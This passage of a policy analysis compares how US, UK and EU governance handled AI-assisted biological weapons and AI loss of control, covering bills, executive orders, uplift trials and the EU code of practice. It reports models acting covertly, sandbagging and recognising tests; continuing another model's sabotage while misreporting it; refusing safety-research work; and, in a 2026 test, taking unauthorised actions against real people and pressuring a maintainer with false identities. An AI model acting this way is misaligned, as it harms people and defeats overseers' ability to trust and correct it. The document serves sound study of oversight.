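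A national security argument might protect the issue from this kind of sorting. MacKenzie's *Poll* reports a Morning Consult survey of more than 2,000 registered voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. National security ranked first among the AI issues voters wanted the administration to address, and 76 percent thought foreign actors were likely to use AI to harm the United States. But a foreign government with its own laboratories is a different adversary from an amateur with a chatbot, and fear of foreign governments can just as easily become a reason to build AI faster. President Trump has used China as an argument against slowing down.

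Public demand had produced little federal action by the autumn of 2026. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. By 73 percent to 23, respondents thought developing AI safely was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world. Figures as far apart as Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon had also called for federal action, but the House of Representatives was in recess until November. If a majority this large cannot move Congress, differences of a few points in the polls between one danger and another are unlikely to matter much.

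### Two proposals in the Senate

A bill's sponsors and cosponsors are better evidence of what lawmakers will support than an opinion poll is. Two proposals allow a rough comparison, since one dealt with weapons and the other defined loss of control separately.

In April 2024, Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King published a framework for mitigating extreme biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks from AI. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations that were either general-purpose or intended for work in one of those four fields. Sellers of large quantities of advanced hardware would report their sales, developers would notify the government when they built a frontier model and keep it secure, and a federal body would evaluate and license models before release. The senators left open whether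 that body should be a new agency, an interagency group, or part of the Commerce or Energy Department.

Senators from both sides agreed on the risk of weapons misuse and outlined all three arrangements (evaluation, reporting and access) around it, which fits fairly closely with the argument for starting with biology. In December 2024 they turned the framework into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, and the Democrat Maggie Hassan joined as a fifth sponsor. The bill, which would have set up a review office in the Commerce Department, died when that Congress ended a few weeks later. Romney, its leading Republican, retired from the Senate at the same time.

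Hawley and Blumenthal, who had led the July 2023 hearing, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Their bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deploying them, and would fine those who did not at least $1 million a day. Stix and colleagues point out that the department would have to evaluate the likelihood of dangers including loss of control. The bill also covers adversaries using AI as a weapon.

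The bill's definition of loss of control, as quoted by Stix and colleagues, is very broad. It includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, changes its safety constraints without authorisation, pursues goals its designers did not intend, or subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms. It does not require the loss to be lasting. Read literally, it could cover a programming assistant that deletes a file it was told to keep, which Stix and colleagues would call deviation at most. This breadth makes the definition harder for developers to evade, but officials would have to decide which of many small failures deserve attention.

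Congress had not enacted the bill a year later. The weapons proposal had more sponsors, first four and then five, compared with two for the loss-of-control proposal. Both had sponsors from both parties, and neither became law. With so few sponsors, the difference may be due more to Romney's standing or the political climate of 2024 than to the danger each proposal addressed.

Concern about biological misuse could still have helped lead to the later bill, since its sponsors had heard Amodei recommend exactly that approach. But the same hearing also covered loss of control, which Blumenthal raised himself, and the bill's history can be explained without biological misuse.

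### Executive Order 14110

The executive branch went further than Congress for a while. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 turned what had been a promise to the White House in July into a legal duty. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Companies that were developing or planned to develop a "dual-use foundation model" had to report to the Commerce Department on their training activities, the measures that protected those activities from theft, who held the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming.

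Under the order's definition, such a model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), and be useful in many contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use CBRN weapons; enabling powerful offensive cyber operations; and evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

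Biden's officials therefore included evasion of control in the federal definition from the start, rather than writing a rule for weapons and widening it later. The interim red-teaming instructions also covered a mix of risks, calling for results on biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication.

Biology did get special treatment in the computing thresholds. Until the Commerce Department settled on something better, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses and bacteria, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower, so some models were covered only because they dealt with biology. There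 was no equivalent threshold for models with unusual autonomy, and it is hard to see what officials would have measured to set one.

NTI's *Risky Business* explains the problem that the lower figure was meant to reduce. Biological design tools have narrower uses and training data than language models, so they need less computing power to become capable, and a threshold based on computing alone may miss them until the risk has become apparent. NTI wanted regulators to consider the type and amount of biological data as well. The newsletter Hyperdimensional called the reporting requirement the order's most consequential provision, but doubted that anyone knew enough about what makes a model dangerous in biology to say where a threshold should be.

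The order also addressed the physical side of the problem. It led to rules for companies that make custom DNA and other nucleic acids, and from October 2024 federally funded researchers had to buy from suppliers that screen purchases, according to Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules*. Loss of control has no comparable supplier that the government could ask to screen orders. Experts quoted by Axios also wanted governments to evaluate models trained on especially sensitive biological data before release.

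The reporting duty ended before it became routine. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when a new president took office.

### After the change of government

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Republicans had promised this in their platform, arguing that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The platform made no exception for the parts on biological weapons. Whatever support those parts had among Republicans, the revocation ended both the duty to report test results and the lower threshold for biological models. This outcome partly reflects the use of an executive order, which a president can revoke alone, whereas a statute on either danger would have been harder to remove.

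Biological risk soon returned to federal AI policy as a focus of model testing. The Biden administration had created the US AI Safety Institute to test models and write guidance. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that regulation had been used under the guise of national security and that the new centre would not hold innovators back. But CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models. The department said the centre's evaluations would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

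The announcement did not include loss of control among its examples. The nearest item was looking for backdoors and other covert malicious behaviour, which the announcement connected with foreign AI systems. That concerns a hostile developer who plants something in a model, whereas a misaligned model may deceive a well-meaning developer. The word "demonstrable" also favours dangers that testers can already measure. Officials could perhaps have studied deception under this wording, but they were not obliged to.

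The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, does more to address biological misuse than loss of control. It tasks CAISI with evaluating frontier models for national security risks, mainly cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. It would also require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and would help those suppliers share information about suspicious customers. For control, the plan proposes a government-funded research programme, led by the defence research agency DARPA, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), methods of controlling AI systems, and robustness against attack. It would not require developers to report to the government on control.

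The biosecurity passage resembles what Dean Ball recommended in a Hyperdimensional essay in early 2024. He argued that governments should try to stop bioweapons by regulating specialised equipment rather than AI, because software spreads too easily to police. He proposed compulsory screening of synthesis orders, export controls on synthesis machines, and identity checks for customers of automated laboratories. Ball later joined the White House and worked on the Action Plan. In this case, concern about biology led to proposals for regulating laboratories and their suppliers, which would not increase oversight of AI.

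Even on biology, attention did not lead to strong administration. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 meeting in Washington of more than 50 experts, with staff from two Democratic congressional offices and officials from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. Much of what it reports would have been familiar in 2023. Several participants complained that responsibility was scattered among agencies and that the subject lacked champions in government. The options that the federation drew from the discussion included a rapid way to measure uplift and stronger screening.

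Testing for weapons risks nevertheless continued. When the AI Policy Institute polled voters in June 2026, it described the federal government as already working with major companies to test advanced models before release, with a focus on cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. Some White House officials were then considering an executive order to create a more formal safety review, which 64 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans in the poll favoured. Similar shares of both parties supported giving the federal testing office a legal basis.

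On September 29, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a weaker measure, a White House accord on "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it morally binding. He had also called warnings about AI a "hoax", as The Pulse of NH notes, and said publicly that the companies had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

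The accord followed a summer of AI hacking incidents and warnings from the companies' own leaders that systems might outsmart people. The executives had not come to the White House because of biological weapons. An outside auditor could examine a company's work on misalignment as well as its biological safeguards, which goes further than CAISI's list of priorities did. But the company can ignore the auditor, so this is a poor replacement for the 2023 reporting duty, which entitled the government to see test results on both dangers.

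Biological misuse has been a more durable concern in federal policy than loss of control. It remained a named subject of federal testing and research policy under a president hostile to his predecessor's rules, although the one provision that compelled developers to report was lost. Loss of control was initially included in the same federal definition but was later dropped. For most of 2025 the executive branch treated it mainly as a research topic, and events gave it a larger role in 2026. The best argument for starting with biological misuse is that weapons testing gave the new administration a reason to keep a federal testing office at all, so its staff and agreements with developers were still in place when concern about control returned. That is plausible, but cybersecurity was an equally prominent reason to keep the office.

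## Trials and government tests: was biological misuse easier to measure?

Experiments only partly support Anthropic's claim that testers could measure weapons risks but could not easily measure autonomous behaviour. Researchers can design a fairly good experiment on biological misuse because they can agree beforehand on what would count as success. But the best experiment so far took eight weeks of laboratory work and another six months to publish, and it did not establish whether the models available at the time were dangerous.

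### How an uplift trial works

The design comes from medicine. Researchers recruit people with little relevant training and randomly divide them into two groups. One group can use AI models and the internet, while the other can use only the internet. Both attempt the same task, and graders decide who succeeded without knowing which group each person was in. With enough participants, differences in skill and persistence even out between the groups, so a large gap in success is probably due to the models. Researchers give the comparison group internet access because a model adds little danger if it only repeats what anyone can find with a search engine.

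Researchers usually report the result as a risk ratio, which is the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it. If 15 of 100 people succeed with the model and 10 of 100 succeed without it, the ratio is 1.5.

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a harmless task instead. This task may be easier than a real attack, because a volunteer in a well-stocked laboratory does not have to set one up, buy materials without attracting attention, or carry out an attack. It may also be harder, because volunteers work to a timetable and are not allowed to ask anyone for help, whereas an attacker could keep trying for a year. Neither a high nor a low success rate therefore proves whether a model would help a terrorist succeed.

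The model's performance can also be misleading. Karnofsky pointed out in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment that a model that does badly in a test might do better with other prompts, further training or more tools. Good results may only mean that the model memorised similar tasks from its training data.

### The studies of January 2024

The first two well-known studies tested planning and research on paper, without laboratory work. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), published by the research organisation RAND, describes an exercise in which twelve teams of three researchers played attackers. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan for one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult seeking a global catastrophe. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams each also had one of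 two unnamed language models.

Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 to 9 on biological and on operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan that scored 9 for biology and 1 for operations would get 3, rather than the 5 an ordinary average would give. This is sensible because an attack that fails on either count fails altogether. They found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without a model. They concluded that the models of summer 2023 were not capable of helping to plan such an attack, but said they had not measured how far short the models fell.

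The internet group had only four teams, so a modest effect would have been almost impossible to detect. The teams' make-up seems to have mattered more than the models. RAND added a few teams with different backgrounds, including one that knew language models very well but had no background in biology or operations. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noted that this team's average score was almost double that of the corresponding regular teams.

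A few days later, OpenAI published a larger study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), of 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use GPT-4, and the biologists had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone completed five written tasks covering the stages from the first idea to the release of an agent. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI acknowledged that a study of 100 people could detect only very large effects.

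Critics disputed even the finding that the result was not statistically significant. According to Walsh, it would have been significant if OpenAI had not applied a statistical correction that set a stricter threshold. He also objected to the scoring because a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone with most of a plan could score about as badly as someone with none of it.

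That spring the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, drew on both studies in *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*. It described an "about-face" among experts, who had called bioterrorism with chatbots horrifyingly easy in 2023 and now found little added risk. ITIF concluded that early proposals, such as a ban on open-source language models, would have stifled innovation without addressing the biosecurity problem. It preferred to strengthen existing biosecurity policies that apply whatever technology an attacker uses.

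ITIF had reason to complain that people had proposed drastic measures on thin evidence. But two small studies of planning could not support the claim that language models add no significant capability, or refute Amodei's forecast, which was about later models. The episode still shows that the second step is politically weak, because opponents can treat every inconclusive measurement as a reason to wait.

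### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The next major study tested laboratory work instead of written plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and describes the study as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. An independent statistician assigned 77 to the group with language models and 76 to the internet group.

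The five tasks represented the stages of building a virus from a known genetic sequence and used only harmless materials. Participants received a goal and a list of supplies, but no instructions. The main measure, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants in the model group could use the latest systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

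Almost everyone failed. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without. These rates were far below what the researchers had assumed when they decided how many participants they needed, and below what specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted:

| Percentage completing the core sequence | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
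| Researchers' assumption | 18.8 | 40.4 |
| Forecast | 12.0 | 27.0 |
| Result | 6.6 | 5.2 |

The models did not do what the forecasters expected, but two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead of the internet group. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, which at the internet group's rate would be a rise from about 7 percent to 12 percent.

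Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval runs from a reduction of about a quarter in the chance of success to more than a doubling. They put the probability of any benefit at about 85 percent. The same analysis estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with similar uncertainty, so it gave no sign that the gain compounds across steps.

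Other results suggest modest help. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without. This difference fell just short of statistical significance, but among participants who attended nearly every session it was larger and significant. People with models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 recorded steps. However, they became less confident during the trial that the models were helping, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

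These results are inconclusive. The pattern of small gains was consistent and the interval includes a doubling, so chatbots cannot be assumed harmless. But about 95 percent of the amateurs could not finish a simplified exercise with the supplies at hand, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that chatbots already turn amateurs into virologists. The observed success rate of 5.2 percent is below the trigger in Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper, a chance of success above roughly 10 percent. However, with so few people, a standard calculation puts the upper end of the uncertainty at about 13 percent. The trigger also refers to making and releasing a real weapon, which this exercise did not attempt.

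The trial used models from mid-2025, and the newest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available to participants only in August, near its end. Hong and colleagues warned against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, because people were getting better at using such systems and specialised biological tools were improving. Evidence that arrives several model generations later can correct forecasts, but it is of little help to a developer deciding whether to release the next model.

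Researchers also disagree about what these trials should measure. Much of the confidence that novices would fail rests on their lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that manuals leave out. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, RAND, 2025) argues that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build an explosive. The trial gives this argument some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which the trial's researchers had expected to be difficult. The low success rates in the later tasks are evidence against it, although an attacker would have longer than eight weeks.

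### Safeguards without proof

Anthropic and OpenAI acted without waiting for the trial's results. As a precaution, Anthropic switched to stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, a month before the volunteers entered the laboratory. In July, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. It treated the system as highly capable in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that a novice could use it to cause severe harm.

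Both decisions follow from how biological tests work. Once a model passes the easy question sets, its developer knows only that it can no longer rule out the danger. The developer can then run a much more expensive trial, which may be as inconclusive as the one in Cambridge, or assume the model is dangerous. In his Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky had recommended leaving a "buffer", so that safeguards would apply when tests suggested that a dangerous capability was near.

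Caution makes sense when wrongly declaring a model safe could kill many people and wrongly declaring it dangerous costs money and inconveniences some biologists. But it changes what "measurable" means in the second step. By 2025 testers could clear a weak model but could not prove that a strong one was dangerous, and companies took precautions because they could not prove that the strong models were safe. A law based on this practice would have to require developers to prove that their models are safe. A law that required the authorities to prove danger first would probably not have applied to either model.

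### Testing what a model tends to do

To measure propensity, testers put a model in a simulated situation where lying, cheating or disobeying would be useful, give it an ordinary task, and count how often it misbehaves. These tests are much quicker than an uplift trial, need no laboratory, and can produce thousands of results. But the results are hard to interpret if the model recognises the test.

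*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Apollo Research with OpenAI, is one of the most informative studies. It examined scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to cite and apply written rules against deception. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training exercises, and counted covert actions such as lying, sabotaging useful work and deliberately doing badly in a test. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

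The apparent near-complete success in these figures could mean that the training stopped the models from scheming or that it made them better at hiding it, since both would look the same from outside. Apollo Research looked for signs of hiding in the models' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. After the training, explicit remarks about being under evaluation rose from 2.3 to 4.5 percent of samples for o3, and from 0.9 to 5.5 percent for o4-mini. The researchers also altered o3's reasoning and found that thinking about being evaluated made the model less likely to act covertly. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models recognizing tests more often.

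The share of samples with such remarks can also rise without training against scheming. In a separate OpenAI training run that aimed only to make a model more capable, it rose from 2.0 to 20.6 percent. This is troubling because it suggests that propensity tests become less reliable as models improve, even when nobody intends it. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that models might be learning to recognise tests faster than researchers were improving them. The percentages may also understate how often models recognise tests, since a model can do so without writing it down.

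Apollo Research did not claim that these models were dangerous schemers. The models often misjudged the purpose of a test, and Apollo found no evidence that they pursued longer-term misaligned goals on their own initiative.

Apollo observed models deliberately underperforming, and a model could do the same on biology questions to avoid restrictions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a 2026 paper on AI governance, argues more generally that compulsory evaluation is necessary but not sufficient if a system can conceal its abilities from evaluators. Concealment has so far been a much smaller problem for biology, where the main uncertainty comes from people and laboratories.

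### Government tests for sabotage

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has taken propensity testing further than most government bodies, and first published results in November 2025. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested GPT-5 and three Claude models, one of them before its release. Each model acted as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. The researchers confirmed no case of sabotage, though two of the Claude models often refused to help with safety research.

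AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a larger round from April 2026, with 297 scenarios and four Claude models, including pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Again, no model began to sabotage research unprompted. But if each scenario counts as one independent trial, zero in 297 is still compatible with a true rate of about 1 percent, which could mean many incidents at a company where models do thousands of research tasks.

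AISI therefore added a second test, in which the tested model took over sabotage that another model had started. Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent, Opus 4.6 in 3 percent and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued, its outward account of the work differed from its private reasoning in 65 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The situation is artificial, though a model could inherit another's work in a real company. AISI did not know how well willingness to continue sabotage predicts willingness to start it.

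The models' ability to recognise the tests was a problem here too. When the institute asked them directly, all four could reliably tell its April scenarios from records of real use. In the 2025 study, models did little better than chance on a similar question. That earlier comparison used ordinary coding tasks with no temptation to misbehave, run through the institute's testing software, so the two results are not a clean measure of progress. They do suggest that it is easier to make the software look real than to make the temptation look real. The institute also conceded, in an AISI post on the earlier study, that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its method might not catch this.

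### The 122 runs of July 2026

AISI's most striking evidence about propensity came from its tests of hacking ability. In July 2026, the institute was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses in those tests. Seven models made 122 runs in total. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of these runs took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the open internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions that AISI counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

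In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it, but the volunteer refused. The institute found no evidence of lasting harm and stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that the institute considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

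By these counts, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, or 3 percent. These are not general rates. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts left by an earlier one, so the runs were not independent. AISI had also allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules, but in others the agent broke the rules even though it had what it needed.

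The institute also could not say whether the agents understood that they were affecting real people; its early analysis was mixed. In Apollo's experiments, awareness of a test made the model behave better, but an agent that believes everything around it is part of a hacking exercise may behave worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. If so, test awareness can distort measurements in either direction, and testers cannot assume that real behaviour is worse than what they observe.

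Tests designed to detect spontaneous sabotage found none by Mythos Preview. Three months later, its successor deceived a stranger during a test of hacking ability. The results do not contradict each other, because the models and situations differed, but they are a reason to examine what models do in capability tests as well as whether they succeed. The hacking test supports the argument about reusable testing better than any of the planned experiments do, because it was designed to measure misuse and also revealed misalignment. However, it measured hacking, and a set of biological questions would have given an agent no comparable opportunity to misbehave.

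### How the British institute came to test for both

The British government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the renaming as part of a shift from general AI safety towards national security. The institute's public record does not fit very well with the usual account of starting with biology, which would predict an office that began with weapons and later added control.

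According to AISI, its first technical results, published between February and May 2024, covered cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities together, as well as the strength of safeguards. Agent capabilities are what a model can do on a long task by itself, and a model without them could hardly escape human control. Part of the loss-of-control question was therefore in the published tests from the start, alongside biology. Tests of what models do unasked came about eighteen months later. By late April 2026 they were routine enough that AISI published three posts on model behaviour within five days, covering flattery, sabotage and the effects of a model's environment.

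The institute could add this work without setting up a new office. In May 2024, AISI reported that it had more than 30 technical researchers and had released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Inspect runs conversations and tasks with tools, so it can be used for a chemistry question or a simulated AI company. The same public body pays for both misuse and sabotage testing. The sabotage tests came from its Red Team, and attacking a model's safeguards against misuse is good preparation for designing situations that might lead it to misbehave. The biologists' knowledge was probably much less useful for this.

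Access to models carried over too, though not completely. For the hacking tests, developers let AISI switch off their filters because they regarded it as a trusted testing partner. For the sabotage tests, Anthropic supplied unreleased models. But testers studying how a model tends to behave also need to read its reasoning. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* records that the institute saw the full chain of thought for the Claude models but not for GPT-5. Testers also need records of ordinary use for comparison, and in that study AISI relied on its own staff's work with Claude's coding tool. Developers hold far more such records, including records of what their models do inside the company.

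On this evidence, the topics largely developed together, though tests of capability matured before tests of propensity. Biology may have helped to justify the institute's budget, especially after the change of name, but hacking could have done so as well and has a closer technical connection to loss of control. The institute's history shows that one group of testers can test for both dangers, but it gives little reason to think they had to begin with pathogens.

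The institute's access still depends on the companies' consent. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that no one has to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses access before release, and that a bill to make evaluation compulsory had not passed by early 2026. A company that disliked the July report could decline the institute's next request.

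## The EU code of practice: how loss of control was written in, and what it requires

Britain's institute tests models with the companies' consent, whereas the European Union legally requires companies that put the most advanced models on its market to test them for the gravest risks. The EU's code of practice applies largely the same duties to CBRN weapons and to loss of control. However, the code is a poor example of concern about biological misuse leading to broader oversight, because the AI Act's explanatory text already mentioned the issue of control before drafting of the code began.

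### From the AI Act to the code

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Its Article 55 sets four duties for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning the companies that develop these models and place them on the market. A provider must evaluate its model, including by attacking it as an adversary would. It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks from developing, selling or using the model. It must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

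Neither Article 55 nor the Act's definition of systemic risk names a particular danger. The definition covers risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order.

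Recital 110 gives the examples. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, which help courts and officials interpret it but impose no duties. Recital 110 first names some general harms, such as major accidents and disruption of critical sectors, then lists dangers to which "international approaches" had drawn attention. The first item is intentional misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second is CBRN risks, including lower barriers to entry for making weapons. Later items include hacking, models that control physical systems, models that copy themselves or train other models, discrimination and disinformation.

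The wording makes the sources of the items fairly clear. The phrase about control repeats the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023. The items on weapons, hacking and self-replication closely follow the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct, published a few days earlier, which resembles the White House's list from July 2023. EU negotiators agreed on the main terms of the Act in December 2023, so they had diplomatic texts on both dangers available at the same time. Nothing in the recital suggests that they took up weapons first and control later.

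Article 56 of the Act provides for a code of practice to turn these obligations into working rules, as CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains. Signing is voluntary, and following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance. A company that does not sign is still bound by Article 55 and must show its compliance in some other way.

### Three drafts and a final text

The AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and three of their four working groups dealt with systemic risk. The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice*. The final text followed on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline. Over those eight months, the list of risks that every signatory must address shrank from six to four.

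| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, as "loss of human oversight" | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber offence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes, as "automated use of models" | Within loss of human oversight | No separate item | Within loss of control |
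| Large-scale discrimination | Yes | Yes, if illegal | No | No |

The first draft of the code listed the automated use of models as a separate risk from loss of control, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *European AI Office Publishes First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The list of risks had probably reached its final form by the third draft. The model-testing organisation METR based its sample company policy, *Safety and Security Framework*, mainly on that draft, and the policy covers the same four risks as the final text.

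The drafters changed the definition of loss of control more than its place in the list of risks. Perkins Coie paraphrases the first version as a risk from powerful, autonomous models that nobody can contain. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept the words "powerful" and "autonomous" and tied the risk to threats to public safety or to other systemic risks. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, defines the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists misalignment, self-replication, deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, power-seeking, and the autonomous creation of other AI systems as possible sources.

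The final definition of loss of control is broader, so a company cannot avoid it by arguing that its model is not especially powerful or autonomous, or that a lapse of control threatened nobody. The code also lists irreversibility as a contributing, not an essential, characteristic of systemic risks, which supports the reading by Stix and colleagues that a loss of control need not be permanent. The definition of CBRN risk is also broader. The second draft referred to attacks and gave lower barriers for malicious actors as its example. The final text adds accidents, as well as models that let capable attackers do more damage.

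Other changes made the code looser. The second draft had 19 commitments on systemic risk, many with numerical targets, such as a requirement that large companies spend 10 percent of their research hours on exploratory safety research. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reduced the commitments to 16 and dropped the targets, and the final chapter has ten. The second draft also used a RAND scale to set a minimum standard of security against well-resourced criminals and other non-state attackers. Under the final text, each company defines its own security goal, which must cover such attackers.

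### The same five steps for both dangers

A signatory first identifies the systemic risks of its model. For most dangers, it considers broad categories such as public health and fundamental rights, and judges whether a risk is systemic. But it must always assess CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The company then writes scenarios for each risk. A CBRN scenario might follow a novice who asks the model for help at every stage of making a pathogen. A loss of control scenario might begin with a model that writes code on the company's own servers and finds a way to copy itself off them.

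In the second step, analysis, the company gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. The tests have to cover propensities as well as capabilities. The code's list of propensities includes misalignment with human intent, "power-seeking", and collusion with other models. Among the suggested methods, uplift studies and substitute tests for classified subjects are plainly suited to weapons. Simulations are more useful for loss of control, and so are "model organisms", models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the behaviour.

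Samwald and colleagues also defined deception to include a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms, and testers must use advanced techniques to make this less likely. However, the code gives testers a clearer standard for misuse, because they must be at least as skilled as the relevant attackers at drawing out what the model can do. No equivalent benchmark exists for exposing a model that hides its behaviour. For both misuse and loss of control, a company may give a purely qualitative estimate of risk, such as "moderate", where the science supports nothing more exact.

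Outside evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, must test the model for each systemic risk. The company must give the outside evaluators adequate time, with 20 business days as the guide for most tests. Where appropriate, it must also give them access to the model's chain of thought, its internal workings and a version with the fewest safeguards. Anthropic had shown the British institute its models' full reasoning while OpenAI had not, so the requirement could settle an argument that testers now have with each company separately. The code's list of information for evaluators includes training data and past test results, but not records of the model's work inside the company, which testers of misalignment particularly need.

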